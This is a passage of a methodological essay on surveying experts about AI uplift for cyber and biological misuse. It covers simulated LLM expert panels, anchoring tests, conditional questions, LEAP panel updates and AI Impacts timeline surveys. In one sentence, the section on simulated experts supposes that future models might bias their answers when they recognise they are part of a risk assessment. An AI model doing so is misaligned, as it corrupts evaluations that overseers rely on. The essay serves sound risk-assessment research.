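There are some signs that the simulated experts inherited the anchor. In two of the nine scenarios, their figures implied that current AI would reduce the risk. They cited "operational friction" and the danger that AI tools would mislead the attackers, which sounds much like the usual complaint about hallucinations. But that question was about current AI, and this may be a fair judgment of it. Part of the fall was also a statistical side effect, because the simulated experts gave narrower ranges than the baseline had. And in at least one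 other scenario, they described current AI as unable to help with sophisticated attacks but a model that solved the whole benchmark as probably able to, a distinction that a fully anchored panel would not have made.

Lorenz and Fritz tested simulated panels more systematically. They hid one AI system's benchmark score, gave a simulated panel the scores and descriptions of the other systems, and asked it to estimate the missing score. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores on three security benchmarks, and the average error was about 5 percentage points.

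The panel's accuracy is impressive, but most of the hidden scores lay between scores it could see. A forecast about a future model has to go beyond the visible scores. On one benchmark, the largest error came where the hidden system had beaten every system shown, which is the situation that matters for future uplift.

Lorenz and Fritz also put the Cybench questions to simulated panels. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of Group A by 5 points on average, while the two human groups differed from each other by 16.6. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher still. So, compared with the people, these panels weren't held back by pessimism about current models. GPT-5.1's agreement with Group A doesn't make its estimates right, because nobody knows whether Group A's estimates were right.

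On the ransomware questions, the simulated panels disagreed most about the most capable models. Given a baseline of ten criminal groups, GPT-5.1's median estimate for the strongest AI was 27 groups, Claude Opus 4.1's was 175 and the human experts' was 30. In the first round, the choice of underlying model affected the estimates twice as much as the choice of invented role. After the simulated experts saw a summary of one another's answers, the differences between roles almost vanished, so five roles played by one model are closer to one opinion than to five.

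The clearest case of anchoring came from the wording of a question. The ransomware worksheet gave 30% as the share of victims who pay and $550,000 as their average payment. Its question about the average ransom could refer either to that $550,000 or to the average over all victims, $165,000. The human experts used $550,000, but four of the five simulated experts in each panel started near $165,000 and adjusted from there. When Lorenz and Fritz specified that the average covered only victims who pay, every simulated expert started within 6% of $550,000.

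In the original version, one simulated expert running on Claude Opus 4.1 read the question as intended and estimated $575,000. It cut the figure to $275,000 after a summary mentioned that one estimate was notably higher than the rest, so the discussion round spread the misreading of the question.

Simulated panels may be more useful for finding such ambiguities than for replacing experts. GPT-5.1 completed the whole ransomware questionnaire in about 11 minutes for $11, so organisers can test several wordings before they ask busy specialists. Simulated experts have a further problem when they forecast AI uplift, because the systems that produce the estimates are closely related to the systems under assessment. Jackson and colleagues describe this as circularity. Future models might also bias their answers if they recognise that they are part of a risk assessment.

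### Asking separately whether the flaw will persist

Sometimes no test represents the task well enough to serve as a condition. The organisers can then make the flaw itself the condition.

Suppose an expert gives 15% as the share of novices who would succeed with a future model. Her written reason is that models invent facts. The organisers then ask her three more questions, and she answers that there is a 40% chance that future models will still invent facts this often, that 15% of novices would succeed if they do, and that 35% would succeed if they don't. Together her answers imply

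0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 35% = 27%.

Her original 15% would be correct only if the flaw were certain to persist, which she doesn't believe. She seems to have forecast the success rate with today's flaw and forgotten the 60% chance that it will be gone.

But the main obstacle may be the novices' lack of manual skill, in which case she might expect only 18% to succeed even with a model that made no mistakes. Her answers would then imply 0.4 × 15% + 0.6 × 18%, or 16.8%, and her original estimate would hardly need to change. The calculation can also lower a forecast. If another expert says 30% but gives the flaw an 80% chance of persisting, with the same 15% success rate if it persists and 35% if it doesn't, the implied figure is 19%.

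The example also shows that the success rate without the flaw is more worth discussing than the chance that the flaw persists. Changing the chance that the flaw persists from 40% to 30% or 50% moves the first result only to 29% or 25%. Changing the success rate without the flaw from 35% to 18% lowers it by more than 10 points. A panel that spends its discussion on whether hallucinations will be solved may be neglecting the larger question of what novices could do with a model that didn't hallucinate.

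The organisers should show her both her 15% and the 27%, and ask which she wants to keep and why. They shouldn't simply replace her figure, because she may have had a good reason for the lower one that the extra questions left out, such as users growing careless as models improve.

The method becomes unwieldy with several flaws. Three flaws that may each persist or disappear give eight combinations, and the chances of each flaw persisting are linked, because a model that hallucinates less will probably give fewer shallow answers too. Experts would find it easier to judge two or three short descriptions of complete future models. These descriptions also need to state how often the model hallucinates, since "still invents facts" could describe a model that errs in one answer in five or one in five hundred. For refusals, the organisers can tell experts whether to assume that the user can get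 round them, as Murray and colleagues did.

### Testing a questionnaire for anchoring

Organisers can measure how much examples of AI output shift a panel's forecasts by using the anchoring index from Jacowitz and Kahneman's *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995). They gave one group a low anchor and another a high anchor, then divided the difference between the groups' median estimates by the difference between the anchors. The index is 0 if the anchors have no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far as the anchors do.

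For an uplift survey, half the panel could read a set of transcripts in which the model succeeds 20% of the time, and the other half a set in which it succeeds 80% of the time. If the groups' median forecasts for a future model are 12% and 24%, the index is

(24 − 12) / (80 − 20) = 0.2.

Every 10-point difference in the success rate of the transcripts has moved the forecast by 2 points.

An index above 0 can reflect legitimate learning as well as bias. Someone who sees a model succeed four times in five has learned something about it and should forecast more uplift than someone who sees it fail four times in five. To remove this effect, the organisers should tell everyone the model's overall success rate and that they picked the transcripts to contain a fixed share of successes. The transcripts then add almost no information about how often the model succeeds, so any remaining effect on the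 forecasts is hard to justify.

The index also means something slightly different here, because the anchors are success rates for a model while the forecasts are success rates for people. It is therefore most useful for comparing questionnaires. If, with the same transcripts, the index is 0.2 for questions about "AI in 2028" and 0.05 for questions about "a model that passes this test", the conditional wording has reduced anchoring.

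A third group that reads no transcripts would show which set of transcripts shifts forecasts more. If its median forecast were 22%, the mostly failed transcripts would have lowered the median by 10 points, and the mostly successful ones would have raised it by only 2.

Expert panels are usually too small for this test. If individual forecasts have a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference between the medians of two groups of 15 has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 12-point difference could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error of the index to 0.05 would take about 80 people per group. Organisers could first try the wording on graduate students in the relevant field and save the scarce specialists for the real survey.

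### Trend data, and whether it is just another anchor

A chart of scores over several model generations would show experts how fast models improve. However, no published uplift survey appears to have shown such a chart to a random half of its experts to test whether it improves their forecasts.

The simulated panels provide some indirect evidence. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and the benchmark and left only the scores, the estimates were useless on two of the three benchmarks, with correlations of −0.22 and −0.40. With the names and descriptions restored, the correlations rose above 0.9. If people are similar, a line on a chart will help them little unless they know which model each point represents, when it came out and what the test involved.

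Trend charts also anchor forecasts, and a badly chosen one can distort them as much as a memorable hallucination can. On Cybench, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 both scored 38%. A chart that ended there would have suggested that progress had stalled, but later Claude models scored 60%, 82% and 93%. A chart that ends at 93% has the opposite problem, because the steep climb may make experts expect an equally steep rise in practical help, and the score itself has little room left to rise.

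Still, a starting point does harm only when forecasters give it more weight than it deserves, and the scores of eight models deserve more weight than one person's memory of five prompts. Organisers can also limit the harm by showing several benchmarks, including ones on which models have improved slowly, and by choosing them before seeing the charts. They can collect a private estimate before showing any chart. To check for anchoring, they can give half the panel the same data drawn differently, for example as failure rates instead of success rates. Since both halves have the same information, any systematic difference between their forecasts would come from the presentation.

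When a conditional question states what the future model can do, experts have little need for a chart of past progress to estimate uplift. The chart should accompany the separate question of when such a model will arrive, because past progress is the most relevant evidence for that.

### Reasons against the estimate, and the model last used

Experiments on people give better support for asking experts why their own estimate might be wrong, though these experiments were not about AI forecasts. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000, *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*) asked car experts to value a used car after mentioning a high or a low price. The suggested price had less influence on experts who also had to name arguments against it. The effect could be weaker for AI forecasts, because car experts know the car market but nobody has seen the models of 2028.

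In an uplift survey, the prompt should target the flaw the expert relied on. Asking "What would a future model have to do differently for your estimate to be much too low?" is more useful than asking the expert to keep an open mind. The organisers should also ask what would make the estimate much too high, because asking only about underestimates would push forecasts up whether or not they were anchored.

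Recording which model each expert last used lets analysts check whether people who know only older models forecast less uplift, though it doesn't correct the forecasts by itself. The record should include the model's version, whether it was free or paid, roughly when the expert used it and for what kind of task, since "ChatGPT" could mean any of a dozen systems.

A difference in estimates between users of old and new models wouldn't prove anchoring, because people who try every new release may already have been more enthusiastic about AI and may also know more about it. But if the gap is large when the question refers to "AI in 2028" and small when the same people answer a conditional question, their different views of AI progress are a likely cause. The organisers should ask about past use after collecting the estimates, because the question could remind experts of bad answers they got from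 chatbots.

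## How quickly experts changed their estimates as models changed

Knowing which model an expert last used helps to explain a single estimate, but researchers have to ask experts again to find out whether their estimates keep up as models improve. Researchers have done this for forecasts of general AI progress, but hardly at all for uplift.

### Measuring a change of mind

The basic method is to put the same question to the same people twice, and compare how far their forecasts moved with how far the results moved. The comparison has to allow for progress that the experts already expected. Suppose a panel forecasts in 2025 that the best model will score 30% on a test in 2026 and 50% in 2028. If the 2026 score is 30%, AI has improved but the panel has no reason to change its 2028 forecast. If the score is 50%, the panel was 20 points too low, and its responsiveness is

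change in the later forecast / (result − earlier forecast of that result).

If models beat a panel's forecast by 20 points and the panel then raises its 2028 forecast from 50% to 56%, its responsiveness is 6/20, or 0.3. This is reasonable if most of the surprise was luck, or a gain that would have come by 2028 anyway. If the models' lead over the forecast will last, the panel should raise its 2028 forecast by the full 20 points, for a responsiveness of 1. If models are also improving faster than the panel thought, the figure should be above 1. A low figure therefore doesn't prove that the panel anchored on its old forecast, but the panel should be able to explain why it expects the lead to shrink.

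A panel's average can also move when nobody changes their mind. Suppose 50 experts forecast that 10% of novices will succeed with AI, and another 50 forecast 30%. The average is 20%. If 25 of the experts who forecast 10% drop out, it rises to 23.3%. Comparing only the people who answered both times removes this error. But people who stay on a panel probably follow AI more closely than those who leave, so they may update faster than experts in general. Rewording a question can also shift the average. Organisers who have to reword one can give a random half of the panel the old version to measure the effect.

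### The LEAP panel

Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, describe what they call the first continuous panel survey of AI experts. The Forecasting Research Institute launched the panel, known as LEAP, in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. About once a month, members answer five or six questions and explain their answers. In the first three rounds, 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, with prizes for accuracy.

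Although the experts were well paid, the number who completed the survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by only 4% between the second and third.

The panel's questions have also had problems with background figures and wording. Respondents read that generative AI assisted 2% of American work hours, and their median forecast for 2030 was 18%. A later version of the paper that supplied the 2% figure gave a range with a midpoint of 4.1%. If the institute repeats the question with the new figure, forecasts may rise even among people whose view of AI hasn't changed.

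Another question asked what share of panelists would choose "rapid" as the best description of AI progress at the end of 2030. Murphy and colleagues reported the average answer, 23%, as the chance of rapid progress, and the institute changed this wording after readers objected. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate would still answer 20% if they expected a fifth of the panel to choose "rapid". A later survey that asked for the probability of rapid progress would therefore not be comparable.

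The Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question for the first time in wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, about nine months after wave 1. It asked how important AI will be by 2040, using forecaster Nate Silver's scale. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at level 8 ("technology of the century") and agriculture at level 9. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of the 264 experts and superforecasters who completed both waves. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

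The experts' average forecast rose much less sharply, from 7.86 to 8.06. The two figures are compatible because a tiny revision can change someone's likeliest outcome. An expert who gave 36% to level 7 and 34% to level 8 would only have to shift two percentage points from level 7 to level 8. Increases and decreases also partly offset each other in the average. While 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, 15% went up by more than one level and 11% went down by more than one.

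Superforecasters moved from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice as far as experts, which narrowed the gap between the two groups. They may have learned more from nine months of AI progress, or read the experts' forecasts, which the institute publishes. Nobody can yet tell whether either group moved far enough, because the forecasts are for 2040 and the outcome depends on economics and regulation as well as on models.

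### Reasons for slow and fast forecasts

In their written reasons, two LEAP experts drew opposite conclusions from the two and a half years since ChatGPT's release. One saw nothing in that period to justify expecting rapid progress in the next five years. The other thought it had brought immense progress and expected highly autonomous systems.

Experts who forecast fast progress usually extrapolated, pointing to steadily rising scores, the growing length of the tasks that models could complete, and the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Those who forecast slow progress expected it to level off, or thought that energy, training data or the basic design of language models would limit AI. One expert gave a flaw of current models as a reason for a low forecast of AI's use in science in 2030, writing that "AI is a black box that hallucinates".

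An analyst can use reasons like these to judge when an expert ought to reconsider. Some experts doubted that AI would help to solve a famous open problem in mathematics because models solved fewer than 10% of the hardest questions on the FrontierMath benchmark. Once the score rises, that reason no longer holds, and an expert who keeps the same forecast needs another one. An expert who cited slow regulators would not need a new reason. If an expert says only that "models hallucinate", without giving a rate, it is less clear when they should reconsider. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) surveyed 277 experts and asked how many panelists would still consider particular limitations serious in 2030. Repeating that question would show whether their view of the flaws is changing.

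### Forecasts that results soon overtook

Short-term benchmark forecasts can be compared directly with results. In wave 4, from 20 November to 20 December 2025, panelists forecast the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one quarter's set of problems, reaching the 2030 forecast almost five years early.

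However, the set had only 15 problems, and no earlier model had solved more than one, according to a reader's comment on the institute's post. The 14% forecast therefore amounted to about two problems, twice the previous best, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time. Since the question was about the best score by any model, several models had a chance to score well by luck. If eight such models each took a similar test, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them solved at least five. The forecast was probably too low, but by less than it appears from the percentages alone.

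In wave 8, panelists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. This is the length of software task, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it, that a model completes four times in five. METR's best measurement when the survey opened was 1.5 hours, and the median expert forecast 3.4. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. That was about 84% of the increase the experts expected by the end of December:

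(3.1 − 1.5) / (3.4 − 1.5) = 0.84.

The experts were forecasting the year's best result, so the final figure can't be lower than 3.1 hours unless METR revises its measurement. Their forecast could therefore be far too low, but hardly too high.

Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months is a doubling about every seven months. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a researcher at a leading AI company said they planned on a doubling every four months, based on the tasks that models complete half the time. At the four-month rate, 1.5 hours would have grown to about 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

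Some of the jump to 3.1 hours probably happened before the survey opened, because METR can only measure a model that already exists. If so, the panel's starting figure was out of date, and the experts misjudged the best existing model as well as the pace of progress. The first biology panel seems to have made a similar mistake about the virology test.

The same experts' long-term forecast is harder to understand. Their median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. Going from 3.4 to 8 hours takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the experts' medians imply a doubling every seven months until December 2026 and then one about every two and a half to three years. These are group medians, and some experts do expect progress to flatten. But an organiser who saw this pattern in one expert's answers should ask what will cause the slowdown.

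### Old answers in new publications

AI Impacts, a research group, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asks when there will be a 50% chance that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey, gives the results.

| When researchers answered | Year with a 50% chance |
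|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 |
| October 2023 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 2042 |

The expected date hardly moved in six years, then came 12 years closer between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period in which ChatGPT was released. Portfolio describes the whole change as a fall in the waiting time from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year fall came from time passing, so the 19-year change in the date better measures how much experts updated.

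The forecast moved five years in the 14 months between the October 2023 and December 2024 answers, or about 4.3 years per year. AI Impacts had released a paper on the first answers by January 2024 but published the second in September 2026, after a 21-month delay. Someone who dates the surveys by publication would see the same change spread over 32 months, or about 1.9 years per year, and would conclude that researchers updated less than half as quickly as they did. The delay also leads readers to treat a forecast from late 2024 as the opinion of people who had seen the models of 2026.

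Journal publication can make old survey answers look new again. When the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the October 2023 survey, PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* reported that researchers had released it "this month".

These surveys don't track the same people. The last three are based on answers from 738, 2,778 and 1,580 researchers, and only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented because their employers now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts uses to draw up its list. The questions have changed less than the sample. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes them as nearly identical to those of 2016 and 2022.

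A question's wording affects both the forecast and how quickly it appears to change. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116 in the 2023 survey and 2098 in the 2024 survey. The date moved 18 years under this wording and five under the other, and in 2024 the two wordings still gave dates 56 years apart.

Comparing surveys by different organisations is riskier still. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers, 22.3% of whom said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already existed. Five months earlier, the median LEAP expert had forecast AGI for 2050. The gap between these results tells us almost nothing about how much anyone changed their mind, because the surveys defined AGI differently. The October survey required a system to match a well-trained person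 across a wide range of intellectual tasks, while LEAP required it to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost.

### Forecasts that moved later

Good updating sometimes means expecting less from AI or expecting it later. In early 2025, five researchers at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI could surpass people at many kinds of mental work by 2027. In February 2026, they checked their predictions, found that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they expected, and moved their forecast for AGI to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

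The size of the change is plausible. If the scenario allowed three years from the start of 2025, progress at two-thirds of the expected speed would take four and a half years, until mid-2029. This is near the early end of the new range, so the researchers must also have had other reasons to expect delay, or wanted to allow for more uncertainty.

These researchers had forecast faster progress than most LEAP experts, and the same year of results gave them reason to lengthen their timelines while many LEAP experts shortened theirs. If an organiser had scored panelists by how much they shortened their timelines, these researchers would have been marked down for a sensible correction.

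### Uplift across model generations

In published work, no expert panel appears to have answered the same uplift question over several model generations. The panel that forecast Active Site's laboratory trial answered twice, but the second time its members were reacting to a result for models that already existed when they made their first forecasts.

Developers' trials with experts come closest to a series across successive models, although they measure performance rather than forecasts. In Anthropic's virology trials, the average number of critical failures rose from 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 6.6 with Opus 4.6, then fell to 4.3 with Mythos Preview. The groups were small. If critical failures occur independently, the difference between the averages of two groups of ten biologists has a standard error of about one failure. The rise could therefore easily be chance, and so could the overall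 fall from 5.6 to 4.3. The fall from 6.6 to 4.3 is harder to attribute to chance, but the Opus 4.6 group had less time.

Even an accurate average is hard to convert into an estimate of uplift. On the same assumption, 0.4% of plans would have no critical failures when the average is 5.6, and 1.4% when it is 4.3. The share of sound plans would nearly quadruple when the average fell by less than a quarter, but almost all plans would still be unsound. These percentages are only illustrative, because real failures probably cluster in the weaker plans, but they show why one expert could see slow progress in the trials while another saw a fast rise from a very low base.

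Anthropic reported that biologists with Opus 4.5 did 1.97 times as well as those with only the internet. In the trials it reported with Mythos Preview, the average scores were 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, a ratio of 1.73. The lower ratio doesn't show that uplift shrank, because the two ratios come from separate trials and depend heavily on the control group. If scores can't exceed 1 and the control group averages 0.37, even perfect plans would give a ratio of only 2.7, and this maximum falls as the internet-only group gets better.

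Other evidence is hard to add to the series. The experts' ratings of Mythos Preview are opinions of how much it helped, and OpenAI's GPT-4 trial used different tasks and scoring. Developers could build a better series by repeating one task with the same time limit and graders, and by including a group that uses the previous model. With little extra effort, they could also ask the participants and graders to forecast how well people will do with the next model. After two or three releases, the forecasts and results would provide the missing evidence about how experts change their estimates of uplift.

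### What general AI forecasts say about uplift

Until then, organisers have to decide how much to infer from forecasts of AI in general. The inference is strongest for capability. Most LEAP experts work on AI or study it, yet they expected lower programming scores than GPT-5.2 soon achieved. Specialists in biology or security who pay less attention to AI could well make larger errors of the same kind. Murphy and colleagues found few differences between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Only 32 of 408 comparisons were statistically significant, not much more than chance would produce. But the panel has no group of virologists, so this doesn't show that they would give similar answers.

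Experts' underestimates of benchmark scores are a weaker reason to raise their uplift forecasts than to raise their benchmark forecasts, because uplift also depends on the user and the task. The forecasts for Active Site's trial were too high, so an organiser who raised every uplift estimate to correct for underestimated benchmark scores would have made those forecasts less accurate.

Estimates of overall risk don't move together either. Portfolio reports that the median AI researcher's probability of human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 5% in the 2023 survey to 10% in the 2024 survey. The Active Site panel slightly lowered its estimate of the risk of a large outbreak after seeing the trial's result. The questions and respondents differed, but growing concern about AI in general isn't a substitute for asking about a particular harm.

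Individual abilities can also improve suddenly while overall performance rises steadily. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes, for example, that models became much better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. Uplift on one task might similarly jump between two model releases or stay flat through several, and researchers disagree about how predictable such changes are.

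### When to ask again

If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it will have doubled three times since a year-old estimate was made. Asking experts a few core questions every six months would limit this to one or two doublings. Three questions should take less than half an hour, since LEAP experts take a median of 44 minutes to answer five or six.

Some events justify surveying experts again sooner, and organisers should list them before the first survey. The clearest is a model meeting a condition named in the questionnaire. Others are a new uplift trial, a major change in a capable model's safeguards or in who can use it, and evidence that a flaw many experts cited has become much rarer. More general milestones are easy to monitor. The researcher who planned on four-month doublings suggested watching for a 40-hour time horizon, which might take another five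 doublings, or 20 months.

The events that prompt organisers to ask experts for new estimates should include disappointments, such as a year without improvement on the relevant test or the discovery that a benchmark is faulty. If organisers asked again only after impressive launches, they would collect every new estimate when enthusiasm was highest. Regular rounds provide a check on this, as does a small group of new experts, who have no earlier answer to defend.

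Organisers can also ask in advance how experts would respond to a result. METR (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in which eight experts and ten superforecasters predicted how much AI progress would accelerate, and how this would affect society, given several hypothetical test results. In an uplift survey, an expert might say that her forecast is 10% now but would be 18% if the next trial found that success rates doubled. If it does, the organisers can use 18% as a provisional estimate until she answers again. If she then says 12%, she has made only a quarter of the revision she predicted. She may have noticed a weakness in the trial or be staying too close to her old number, and the organisers can ask which.

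Every published estimate should carry a date stamp that records what its authors knew. An invented example might read:

> The median estimate was 14%, and half of the answers were between 8% and 22%. Thirty-one experts answered between 2 and 13 March 2027. Most had last used a model released in late 2026, but six had used none since 2025. All assumed that users could get round refusals. The newest trial they had read about tested models from mid-2025. We will ask again by September 2027, or as soon as a model passes the test in question 4.

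The stamp should include the dates when experts answered, since the publication date can be almost two years later. It should also name the model versions, including any that the organisers demonstrated. If the full analysis will take many months, the organisers can publish the medians and the stamp within a few weeks and the longer paper later.
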